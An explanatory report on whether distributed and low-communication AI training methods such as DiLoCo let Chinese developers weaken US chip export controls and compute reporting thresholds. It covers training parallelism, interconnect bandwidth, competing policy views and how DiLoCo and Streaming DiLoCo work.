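# US-China Competition for AI Computing Power and Distributed Training

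## How large models are trained on many chips, and why connections matter

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China to limit the computing power that Chinese developers can put into their most capable models. Until recently, such models were each trained in a single data centre, where thousands of chips sit close together on a very fast network. Researchers have since published methods that let separate groups of chips train one model while exchanging far less data, which can travel over ordinary long-distance lines. The best known of these methods is DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind. If a developer can train one model across several small or distant data centres, the restrictions may limit Chinese developers less than US officials intend. However, the restrictions may still work as intended, because the developer would still need the chips.

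Officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, describe the aim of the controls mainly in military terms. The BIS rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to deny Chinese companies the computing power to train or run models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and other military or intelligence work. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), also from BIS, adds the broader goal of maintaining American technological superiority.

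### Compute

Developers measure computing power, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. They measure a training run by its total FLOP and hardware by its FLOP per second.

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the model processes text in small pieces called tokens, and software adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token better. Each token takes about six operations per parameter: two to make the prediction in the forward pass, and four to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error in the backward pass. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹², or 6 × 10²², floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives this figure for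 INTELLECT-1.

Developers seek more compute because adding it has so far improved models predictably. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the data traffic of training, notes that studies of "scaling laws" find that performance follows regular trends as the model, the data and the compute grow. A company can thus estimate how well a model from a larger training run will perform before paying for the run. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had recently grown about fivefold a year. It also estimated, at the end of 2025, that the world's stock of AI hardware equalled 15.7 million H100s (an Nvidia chip commonly used as the unit of comparison), while the largest single data centres held about 300,000, or less than 2 per cent of the total.

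US export rules rate a single chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of trillions of operations the chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by bit length makes performance comparable across number formats, since a chip can typically do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

Without "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles a chip's nominal speed, the H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second. TPP excludes sparsity, so the H100's TPP is about 15,840 (1,980 × 8). *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the chip's speed as 4 petaflops, or 4,000 trillion operations per second, which is a rounded 8-bit figure that includes sparsity. Nvidia rates its current Rubin chip at 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second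 without sparsity, which gives a TPP of 140,000, nearly nine times the H100's. TPP does not measure how fast a chip can exchange data with other chips.

### Three ways to divide a training run

A single chip is too slow to train a large model and has too little memory to hold it. Avesani and colleagues estimate that the mid-range Nvidia chip they used would process about 10,000 tokens per second when training a model of 1.3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take more than three years. Memory is the harder limit. At two bytes per parameter, a model of 100 billion parameters fills 200 gigabytes, and training often needs four to ten times that amount for intermediate results and bookkeeping, which is more than the 288 gigabytes on a Rubin chip.

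So developers divide the work among many chips. In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, usually one to ten million tokens. The software computes a gradient, which measures how changing each parameter would change the error, and then adjusts all the parameters together. The tutorial shows three ways to split this work among eight chips, using a small version of GPT-2 with 128 million parameters in 12 layers. Each batch has 524,288 tokens, divided into sixteen mini-batches.

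**Data parallelism** gives each chip (or each group of chips, if the model is too big for one) a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch. Each copy, or replica, computes a gradient from its own text. The replicas then combine their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so they stay identical. This synchronisation happens once per step. The amount of data exchanged depends on the size of the model, not on the amount of text. The gradient has one value per parameter, so at two bytes each it takes up 256 megabytes for the small GPT-2. The chips usually pass pieces of the gradient around a ring, and each of the eight chips sends about 450 megabytes in total.

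**Pipeline parallelism** splits the model between layers, so that each chip holds one or more consecutive layers. Each chip sends its results, called activations, to the next, and the error signal then travels back along the same route. Only neighbours exchange data. In the example, 50 megabytes cross each boundary in each direction for every mini-batch. The weakness of this method is that chips sit idle while they wait for data. Engineers reduce these gaps, called bubbles, by splitting the mini-batch into smaller pieces and sending them through one after another.

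**Tensor parallelism** splits individual layers across chips. Most of the work in a layer is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each chip computes part of the product. The chips must combine their parts before the calculation can continue, which happens twice per layer on the way forward and twice on the way back. Each exchange again involves about 50 megabytes, but in the tutorial's example one is needed every 1.5 milliseconds on the way forward and every 3 milliseconds on the way back.

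Over a whole batch, data parallelism requires the eight chips to synchronise 256 megabytes once. With pipeline parallelism, about 1.6 gigabytes cross each boundary in 32 transfers. With tensor parallelism, the chips combine about 39 gigabytes in 768 exchanges, and the calculation has to wait for each one to finish.

Large runs use all three methods at once, and the split of traffic in a real system is just as uneven. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a network design from the Chinese company Huawei, analyses the traffic from training an in-house model with two trillion parameters. Tensor parallelism produced 52.9 per cent of the traffic, in 4,992 transfers of 360 megabytes. Sequence parallelism, a related method that divides long texts between chips, produced another 44 per cent. Data parallelism produced 1.34 per cent, in 64 transfers of about 712 megabytes, and pipeline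 parallelism 0.14 per cent, in 26 transfers. The remaining 1.5 per cent came from a technique specific to models that route each token to a few of many "expert" sub-networks. This is one company's analysis of one model, and Liao and colleagues expect somewhat different shares for others. Tensor parallelism should still generally produce more traffic than the other two methods, because it needs exchanges more often.

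So about 97 per cent of that traffic can stay among neighbouring chips. Huawei designed its network to suit this pattern, and estimates that nearly 87 per cent of the cables are only about a metre long.

### The links between chips

The links that carry this traffic are called interconnect. Their two important properties are bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second, and delay, the time before the first data arrives. Both get much worse with distance, at three levels.

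Inside a server, chips exchange data over short, dedicated links, which Nvidia calls NVLink. In its current system, Vera Rubin NVL72, these links extend across a rack of 72 chips, and Nvidia gives each chip 3 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth. The previous generation had 1.8, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*.

A network of switches and cables joins the racks across a site. Over this network, a Rubin chip has 0.45 terabytes per second of bandwidth, counting both directions. That is still very fast, but a fraction of its bandwidth inside the rack.

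The data rate between sites depends on who owns the line. In *CrossPipe*, an ETH Zürich study of training across data centres, Chen, Kubicek and colleagues (2025) report that the best equipment on sale carries 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) per second per port over distances up to about 40 kilometres. They measured only 1.4 to 5 gigabits per second between machines in different regions of a public cloud.

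| Level | Typical bandwidth | What normally runs on it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a server or rack | 3,000 gigabytes per second per chip | Tensor parallelism |
| Across a site | 450 gigabytes per second per chip, both directions together | Pipeline and data parallelism |
| Between sites up to about 40 km apart, on dedicated fibre | 25 gigabytes per second per port | Pipeline or data parallelism, if the run spans sites at all |
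| Between distant cloud regions | 0.2 to 0.6 gigabytes per second, as measured | Too slow for standard methods at large scale |

The rows are not directly comparable, because bandwidth inside a building comes with the chip, whereas between two sites the owner can add ports and fibre as the budget allows. A calculation by Epoch AI illustrates how much bandwidth matters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, or about 235,000 steps. If replicas in private homes had to synchronise after every step, at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second and with 32 bits per value, each synchronisation would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

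With one 200-gigabit port instead of the home line, each synchronisation would take three and a half minutes, and all of them together about 1.6 years. A hundred such ports would bring the total below a week. A good cloud connection, at 5 gigabits per second, would take 64 years. Whether a company with its own fibre between nearby sites can use standard data parallelism therefore depends largely on its budget. Someone renting machines in distant regions cannot realistically use it without a way to exchange less data.

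Spending more on a connection does not remove its delay. A signal in optical fibre takes about 5 nanoseconds per metre, or 1.5 milliseconds one way between sites 300 kilometres apart. In the tutorial's example of tensor parallelism, that delay equals the interval between exchanges in the forward pass and half the interval in the backward pass, so the chips would be idle for at least 40 per cent of the time regardless of the link's bandwidth. Chen and colleagues therefore rule out tensor parallelism between sites, leaving pipeline and data parallelism as the candidates.

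It is less clear whether pipelines or replicas suit long distances better. Chen and colleagues favour the pipeline, because the data that crosses a boundary depends on the width of the model and the amount of text in progress, while a gradient grows with every added parameter. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, a gradient has about 24 times as many values as the activations that cross a boundary when each of the model's 128 replicas sends one sequence of text. For DeepSeek-V3, with the same number of replicas, the ratio is 182. A training step includes many such sequences, so the gap over a full step is smaller. But a pipeline cannot delay its transfers, because the next group of chips has nothing to work on until they arrive. DiLoCo and most other low-communication methods instead let replicas work separately for a while and combine their results later, at some risk to the quality of the model.

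### Distributed and decentralised training

Engineers have long used "distributed training" for any run on more than one chip, and every large model is now trained this way. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), a paper on what the new methods mean for AI governance, proposes limiting the term to training that a central entity coordinates across several physically distant pools of compute. Its example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in multiple data centres, though the distances between them are not public.

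Decentralised training, in the same scheme, uses compute contributed by a community, with no central coordinating entity. The example given is INTELLECT-1, the 10-billion-parameter model mentioned above. The startup Prime Intellect pre-trained it using chips on different continents that exchanged data over the internet. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. INTELLECT-1 fits the definition only loosely, because a company organised the run, and Kryś and colleagues concede that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralised. In practice, the distinction depends on whether one organisation or many parties supply the chips.

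The distinction matters a good deal for export controls. A Chinese company that joins three of its own data centres is doing distributed training. It can lease fibre, put similar chips in each building and rely on all of them to stay switched on. The organisers of a decentralised run must cope with slow lines, mixed hardware and contributors who come and go or may submit false results, so success or failure in one setting is only limited evidence about the other. Technical papers also still use "distributed training" in the older engineering sense, so a Chinese laboratory that reports it on ten thousand chips may well mean chips in a single building.

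## The main views on whether distributed training weakens export controls

People who disagree about whether distributed training undermines US policy often have different rules in mind. Export controls limit the type and number of chips a Chinese company can obtain. Reporting thresholds require a developer or cloud company to tell a government about any model, training run or cluster above a set size. Much of the published alarm about distributed training concerns reporting thresholds, and export controls may not have the same weakness.

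### Export controls and reporting thresholds

Both kinds of rule rest on the idea that governments can control compute more easily than the other ingredients of AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, whereas chips are physical objects from an extremely concentrated supply chain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make compute a good target: it is detectable, because a large training run needs buildings and a great deal of power; excludable, because a government can refuse a buyer; and quantifiable, because FLOP roughly indicate what a model can do.

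Reporting thresholds work only if compute can be detected and measured. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for developers. It also required reports from cloud companies with clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations per second and network links above 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari points out that such rules depend on companies' self-reported figures.

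Export controls depend mainly on compute being excludable, meaning that governments can keep particular buyers from getting it. Sellers of sufficiently powerful chips need a licence whether the buyer plans to put them in one building or ten. Ansari notes that the controls also assume officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when a shipment is diverted through a third country, and stop the buyer from renting equivalent compute or combining many weaker chips. The controls do not themselves give officials these abilities.

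A developer training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, assuming each chip sustains 400 trillion useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of its 16-bit speed. If the developer spreads the chips evenly over four data centres, each site performs only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A rule that applies to each site separately may therefore not cover the run, but the developer still has to obtain all 29,000 chips.

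Commentators often mention the two kinds of rule together. For example, the lawyer Anna Gressel says in *Decentralizing AI*, an episode of a law firm's podcast, that decentralised training raises questions about "export controls and regulatory frameworks". The questions are related, but a writer can consistently think that distributed training defeats one kind of rule and not the other.

### Policies that rely on large, visible clusters

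The policy writer Dean Ball made the case against thresholds in late 2024 in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He uses "decentralized training" for any run that spans several data centres, including those of a single company. Ball already disliked thresholds for other reasons. Compute gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold catches more and more small companies. The government could raise the threshold to spare them, but developers also learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Ball's example is GPT-4, which by his account had 1.8 trillion parameters when OpenAI released it in March 2023. Eighteen months later, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on important benchmarks.

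Distributed training adds a way to evade the rules. Ball considers "know your customer" rules, under which a data centre must verify the identity of anyone who rents enough compute to train a large model. Such rules need a cut-off to spare ordinary customers, and lawmakers usually set it as an amount of compute. Ball thinks evaders could use a published cut-off as a guide and split a training run into pieces that each fall below it. Three or four pieces might be enough. Ansari cites a more extreme case from a RAND analysis, in which a developer could in theory have disguised the training of BLOOM, an open model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each.

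Ball acknowledges that this may never work. When he wrote, nobody knew whether a developer could split a run between data centres owned by different companies, how far apart the sites could be, or whether different types of chip could work together. He thought it unlikely that training would ever spread over millions of home computers. He expected progress because almost everyone in the field wants it. Large companies want to pool their sites, start-ups and universities want to share what little they have, and Chinese developers want to get more out of the chips that export controls leave them. He says nothing else about export controls and does not predict that they will fail.

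Others have since applied the argument to particular proposals. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that developers could arrange their hardware to escape rules on registering and monitoring large clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers limiting the speed of the links between groups of chips, which would make training impractical because the chips would spend more than 99 per cent of their time waiting for data. If a method cut communication a hundredfold, the waiting would fall from 99 hours in every hundred to about one, while the remaining hour of calculation would stay the same, making the run about fifty times faster. The new methods could therefore greatly weaken a limit on link speed, but they would weaken a limit on the number of chips much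 less, because they do not reduce the amount of calculation.

Milton Mueller of the Georgia Institute of Technology has a broader objection. In *It's just distributed computing*, he argues that what people call AI is a general function of a worldwide system of data, computing power, networks and software. Governing AI as such would require control over all four, or in his words "total control of distributed computing". He would prefer governments to regulate particular uses of machine learning. Ansari calls Mueller's position the strongest sceptical one in the literature and discusses it together with distributed training. If such training keeps scaling up, Ansari adds, large runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade.

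But Mueller uses "distributed computing" to mean the whole digital economy, not the training of one model at several sites, so his argument would hold even if every model were still trained in a single building. In an earlier version, *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) lists semiconductor controls among the things that AI governance presupposes, and doubts how much any government can achieve while states compete and none has authority over the whole system. US export controls, however, have a narrower purpose than governing AI. They can succeed without total control if they make good chips scarce and expensive for Chinese developers.

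Barath Harithas, writing for CSIS, comes closer to addressing export controls. He argues that national totals of chips matter less than whether at least one Chinese laboratory can gather enough of them for a leading training run. He projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025, compared with 14.3 million in the United States. Many of the Chinese chips were weaker models, but the largest US runs at the time used about 100,000 chips, so China's total was far more than one run needed. Harithas expected Beijing to concentrate chips in huge clusters, but noted that a single cluster might not be necessary because Chinese developers were reportedly already training models across several data centres.

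If he is right, the distance between China's computing sites has made export controls somewhat more effective. Suppose a Chinese developer owns 100,000 chips in five equal groups and can use only one group at a time. A method that joined the groups without loss would make its largest possible training run five times as large without any new chips.

### Controls on the number of chips

Kryś and colleagues agree with Ball about thresholds. They warn of "compute structuring", named after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. They think low-communication methods make it much more feasible. A cloud company might notice the traffic between parts of a run, but it would struggle to recognise the whole run without information from its competitors. The chips in the INTELLECT-1 run synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could lengthen the interval further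 to hide the pattern.

Kryś and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about export controls, expecting controls on chips to remain relevant "at least in the foreseeable future". They argue that low-communication training changes how developers can use compute but "does not imply that less of it is needed". Basic arithmetic supports this, since the number of operations depends on the model and the amount of text, not on where the chips are.

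They also suggest that export controls could focus more on the networking equipment inside servers and on chips' memory speed. DiLoCo and similar methods reduce the need for fast links between replicas, not within them, so restricting the links within each replica would remain effective.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of compute, make a similar argument in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article from around early 2025. They consider the fears overstated because only about a dozen companies own enough chips to train a frontier model, even counting all their sites together. A government could track those companies' purchases. Cloud companies already know how much compute their clients use, and could share that information to catch a client who splits a training run across providers. Anyone building in secret would need several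 large sites and a lot of new fibre between them, and the construction would be hard to hide.

Heim and Pilz discuss whether a government can keep track of developers, and part of their argument does not apply to China. US officials can ask Amazon or Microsoft for records, but they cannot expect the same from a Chinese cloud company. The point about ownership applies better to China, because frontier training takes a very large number of expensive chips and few organisations anywhere can acquire them.

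Epoch AI came to a similar conclusion about training over the internet at the end of 2025. It judged such training technically feasible at the scale of frontier models and found that decentralised runs were growing about twentyfold a year, but thought decentralised developers were unlikely to assemble a frontier amount of compute this decade. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips with built-in means of enforcing agreements, considers it unlikely that anyone will ever train a leading model on a large number of home computers. These forecasts are about volunteers and start-ups, though. A Chinese technology company with several data centres already has chips, but may not have enough of them.

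The *Transformer* article also raises a doubt about reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage of training in which a model produces answers and learns from their scores. RL requires fewer exchanges between chips than pre-training, so a developer relying heavily on it might not need large sites or new fibre. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, cautioned in the article that this was highly uncertain. Heavy use of RL could make training much less visible, but it is less clear how it would affect the number of chips needed, because generating the answers also takes compute.

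Chip controls work by limiting how much compute a developer can put into one model. A developer with five groups of chips can raise that limit by joining them through distributed training. This is the harder problem for the view of Kryś and colleagues, although they are right that the developer's next model needs as much compute as before. How much joining chips weakens the controls depends on how many chips Chinese developers already have and how scattered those chips are.

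### The advantage of those who already have the most chips

If distributed training works well, American companies will use it too. Kryś and colleagues argue that the largest cloud companies can quickly adopt any improvement from start-ups or volunteers that beats their own methods, and then apply it to far more hardware. These companies can also better afford the other things training requires, such as the ultra-fast memory that often makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. On this view, a published method leaves the ranking of competitors unchanged and may even widen the gap between them.

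The history so far fits this view. Google DeepMind developed DiLoCo, and its parent company is one of the world's largest owners of chips. By early 2025, Google and OpenAI had both trained leading models across several data centres. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in *Transformer*, said that Microsoft alone had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its sites.

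These companies want to join sites mainly to get enough electricity. The largest training runs used well over 100 megawatts in mid-2025, and Kryś and colleagues cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Finding one gigawatt in each of five places is easier than finding five gigawatts in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run over about a dozen sites spread across thousands of kilometres, although Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Joining sites helps a company that can buy all the chips it wants but cannot power them in one location, whereas export controls leave Chinese developers short of chips.

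However, when both sides can use distributed training, the developer whose chips are more scattered benefits more. Suppose the developer with 100,000 chips in five equal groups has an American rival with a million similar chips at a single site. Before either adopts the method, the rival can use fifty times as many chips to train one model. After both adopt it, the rival's lead shrinks to ten to one, because the rival had no scattered chips to join. If the rival's chips were scattered in the same way, the ratio would be ten to one both before and after.

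Whether distributed training weakens export controls also depends on what the controls are for. US officials say they want both to maintain technological superiority and to keep particular capabilities, such as automated cyber-espionage, out of Chinese hands altogether. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* predicts that those with more compute will stay ahead even while everyone else's models keep improving. That would satisfy the first aim but be less reassuring for the second, because a developer can reach a dangerous level of ability while still a year or two behind the leader.

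### Other ways to get computing power

Some analysts doubt export controls for reasons that have little to do with distributed training. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that hardware controls alone will largely fail to hold China back, and does not mention training across several sites. It cites widespread reports of smuggling, with Malaysia and Singapore as alleged grey markets. It also argues that better algorithms increasingly make up for missing hardware, with the Chinese company DeepSeek as its main example, and that the AI race is now about putting models to use quickly and effectively as well as building the best one first.

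The argument about algorithms has the same weakness as the argument about distributed training, because American companies can also adopt efficient methods. Smuggling is different because it increases the number of chips China has.

Buyers can also import chips legally and then pass them on. The United States now licenses some sales of advanced chips to China, on condition that the buyer identifies the users and prevents resale and unauthorised remote access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes these conditions as very hard to enforce inside China, where importers can redirect chips, shell companies can hide the real user, and civilian and military work overlap.

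A Chinese company can also rent chips abroad. In May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) called the cloud a "largely unregulated channel". It reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in South-East Asia. BIS has since begun to require licences for data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Such a rule has the same problem as reporting thresholds, because someone has to add up how much compute one customer rents.

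Chinese manufacturers are another source of chips. Harithas projected that domestic production, essentially Huawei's Ascend chips, would supply 1.9 million of China's 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that a new generation of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, is starting to run on Chinese chips. US controls on chip exports cannot block these chips, although separate controls on manufacturing equipment can limit how many China produces and how good they are.

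The remaining route, distillation, needs few extra chips. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, called the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to give similar answers. The student acquires part of the teacher's ability with much less compute than the teacher required. Ansari describes how this could defeat a reporting threshold: a company trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a student that falls below. Distillation can also weaken export controls, because the teacher may belong to someone else. A Chinese developer that questions an American model through its public service benefits from chips it could not have bought. But distillation depends on access to a stronger model, so it is better suited to catching up than to taking the lead.

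Distributed training still matters to those who consider smuggling and renting chips abroad more important. Smuggled chips may arrive in small lots, and a company may have to rent from several data centres in different countries. A developer that can combine these chips in one training run gets more from each lot, provided the methods can handle mixed hardware and several owners, which Ball thought uncertain. Chatham House has another reason to care because it proposes compute thresholds as an extra layer of control, and developers could evade them by splitting a run.

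### The factual questions that divide the views

The writers disagree mostly about factual questions, and some of their views are compatible. Kryś and colleagues hold three of them at once: thresholds become easier to evade, controls on chips still matter, and the largest companies keep their lead. Most of the writers are in the United States or Europe. Harithas tries to reason as a Chinese planner would, but this is an American analyst's guess at Chinese strategy.

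- How much data do the new methods need to exchange, and how often? If ordinary lines are enough, Ball's evader can rent machines almost anywhere. If not, only a company with its own fibre can join distant sites.
- How much efficiency or quality does a developer lose, and at what scale have researchers tested this? A method that wastes a fifth of the computing time costs a developer as much as losing a fifth of its chips.
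- Do the US chip rules depend on connection speed? The more they do, the more a method that tolerates slow links undermines them.
- Do Chinese developers lack chips overall, or do they have enough chips in too many places? Joining sites helps directly with scattered chips. It can help with an overall shortage only if it brings in chips that would otherwise stand idle.
- What have Chinese developers actually done? They have the strongest reason to join sites, so their choices are evidence about whether it is worth the trouble.
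- How does the law count compute that one customer rents at several sites? If officials look at each data centre separately, a Chinese company could split its run abroad in just the way Ball describes.

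## How training works over slow links

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters at two sites, each holding one replica, connected by a line that carries 100 gigabits per second. To synchronise, each replica sends one 16-bit value per parameter, or 1.6 trillion bits, which takes 16 seconds. If each training step consists of 10 seconds of calculation followed by an exchange, the chips are idle for 16 of every 26 seconds, or 62 per cent of the time.

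If the replicas exchange data only once every 100 steps, they compute for 1,000 seconds and then wait for 16, which is about 1.6 per cent of the time. Sending 4 bits per value instead of 16 shortens the wait to 4 seconds, or 0.4 per cent. Adding sites makes the wait somewhat longer. When replicas pass their data around a ring, each of n sites sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the message. This multiple is 1 for two sites and 1.75 for eight, and it never exceeds 2. With eight sites and 16-bit values, the chips would wait 74 per cent of the time if the replicas exchanged data at every step, and 2.7 per cent if they did so every 100 steps.

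INTELLECT-1 was a real training run over much slower links. Its replicas exchanged 8-bit values every 100 steps. According to Epoch AI, they alternated between about 38 minutes of computing and 7 minutes of synchronising, so the chips waited about 16 per cent of the time.

All these calculations assume that replicas can train separately for 100 steps and still be combined into one good model. DiLoCo is a method for combining them.

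### DiLoCo step by step

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) adapted federated averaging, which other researchers had devised to train one model on many mobile phones while each phone kept its own data. Training proceeds in rounds. Let θ be the shared weights (the values of all the parameters) at the start of a round, and k the number of replicas.

1. Every replica starts from θ and trains on its own share of the text for H ordinary steps, the "inner" steps. The replicas exchange nothing during this time. Replica i ends with its own weights, θᵢ.
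2. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The difference is its outer gradient: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
3. The replicas exchange their outer gradients and take the average: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k.
4. An outer update changes the shared weights, using a rule known as Nesterov momentum: m ← βm + Δ, and then θ ← θ − η(Δ + βm). Every replica starts the next round from the new θ.

In the last step, m is a running total of past outer gradients, β sets how much of that total is kept each round, and η sets the size of the update. Douillard and colleagues settled on β = 0.9, η = 0.7 and H = 500. For the inner steps they used AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. An optimiser is a rule for turning gradients into adjustments, and AdamW scales each parameter's adjustment according to that parameter's recent gradients.

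Suppose a parameter's shared value is 1.00 and two replicas finish the first round at 0.96 and 0.98. Their outer gradients are 0.04 and 0.02, which average 0.03. The running total m is also 0.03, so the outer update lowers the shared value by 0.7 × (0.03 + 0.9 × 0.03), or about 0.04. If the average is 0.03 again in the second round, m grows to 0.057 and the value falls by about 0.057. Momentum makes the update larger when successive rounds push the parameter in the same direction, and smaller when they push it in opposite directions. Averaging the replicas' weights instead would move the parameter by 0.03 each time. Douillard and colleagues tried averaging and a relative of AdamW as the outer rule, and both did worse than Nesterov momentum.

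The replicas exchange data only in step 3. With 500 inner steps of 10 seconds each, that would happen about once every 83 minutes. The delay of a long line rules out tensor parallelism between distant sites, but it hardly matters at such intervals, because it adds only a few milliseconds to an exchange that already takes seconds.

### Why DiLoCo is not equivalent to standard training

In standard data parallelism, the replicas stay identical, so averaging their gradients gives the gradient of the whole batch, and splitting the batch among several sites does not change the result, apart from rounding. Under DiLoCo, the replicas' weights start to diverge at the first inner step. Each replica then computes gradients for a slightly different model, so averaging the finished replicas generally does not produce the same model as standard training.

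Suppose a model has one parameter, which the text at one site pulls towards 0 and the text at the other pulls towards 4, three times as strongly for the same distance. Standard training adds the two pulls at every step and settles at 3, where they balance. If each site instead trained its own replica alone for long enough, the replicas would end at 0 and 4, and averaging them would give 2. Further rounds would not correct this, because the replicas would return to 0 and 4 each time. Shorter rounds or similar text at both sites would bring the result closer to 3.

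DiLoCo matches standard data parallelism only when H is 1 and the inner optimiser is plain gradient descent. With AdamW the two differ even at H = 1, because each replica scales its adjustments by its own past gradients. Douillard and colleagues also point out that each outer update pools so much text that it is in effect too large a batch, so the model learns less from each token and each operation than it could. How much less depends on the size of the model, the number of replicas and H, and has to be measured by experiment.

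### Traffic inside a replica

DiLoCo reduces the traffic between replicas but not the traffic inside each one. The chips within a replica still run ordinary training steps, with whatever mix of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism the model needs, and they need the same fast links as before. DiLoCo can reduce only the data-parallel traffic, which was a tiny share of the total in Huawei's analysis. In a run with that mix of traffic, the total would barely change, but very little of it would have to travel far.

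Each site needs enough chips to train a full replica of the model. The AdamW optimizer stores two extra values for every parameter. At 32 bits per value, a 100-billion-parameter model and its optimizer values take up 1,200 gigabytes, which is more than four of Nvidia's Rubin chips can hold, before counting any intermediate results. Training quickly requires far more chips than storing the model does. A replica that processes four million tokens in a 10-second step performs 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, which would take about 600 H100s at 400 trillion useful operations per second each. A developer with 600 H100s in each of ten buildings could run ten such replicas, but a developer with 6,000 H100s, each at a separate site, could not use DiLoCo for this model.

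DiLoCo also needs more memory than standard training. Each replica has to keep the old shared weights and the running total m, so it stores five values per parameter instead of three. Chips within one replica should be of the same type, but replicas at different sites can use different types.

### Streaming DiLoCo

With DiLoCo, the link between two sites is idle for most of a round, then carries a complete set of outer gradients while every chip waits. DiLoCo cuts total traffic by a factor of H, but keeping the wait short still requires as fast a link as before. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes three changes to spread out and shrink this burst.

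They first divided the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronised the fragments in turn. With two fragments and H = 100, for example, the replicas exchange one fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still trains for 100 inner steps between exchanges, and the total traffic stays the same. The largest single transfer shrinks in proportion to fragment size, so dividing a 24-layer model into three-layer fragments cuts it to an eighth.

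Next, they let the replicas keep training while a fragment is on its way. A replica sends its outer gradient for the fragment, carries on for τ steps, and only then needs the average from the others. By that time its own version of the fragment has moved on, so the software blends the two:

new fragment = α × (local version) + (1 − α) × (shared version)

At α = 0 the replica discards the updates it made to that fragment during the transfer, and at α = 1 it takes nothing from the other replicas. Douillard and colleagues tested α values of 0 and 0.5. They recommend an overlap, τ, of at most five steps, because a longer one saved hardly any more time in their simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model.

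Finally, they reduced each value in the outer gradient to 4 bits, one for the sign and three for the exponent, so its magnitude can only be a power of two. The replicas convert the values back to 32 bits before adding them, so that rounding errors do not build up in the sum.

Together, these changes let training run over a much slower line than the 100-gigabit-per-second one in the example at the start of this section. The simulated 100-billion-parameter model had 108 layers, split into 36 fragments of three layers each. At 4 bits per value, a fragment is about 11 gigabits. If it has one 10-second step to cross between two sites, a line of 1.1 gigabits per second is fast enough that the chips never wait. The average load is lower, at 0.4 gigabits per second, which even the slowest connection that Chen and colleagues measured between cloud regions could carry.

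The simulations by Douillard and colleagues are consistent with this estimate. To keep chips busy 95 per cent of the time, Streaming DiLoCo needed between 1 and 5 gigabits per second for models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, while standard data parallelism needed 100, 200 and 300 gigabits per second respectively. Streaming DiLoCo's requirement hardly grew with model size because larger models take longer to compute each step, which leaves more time for the transfer. The simulations counted only traffic between sites, on the assumption that the network inside each site kept up.

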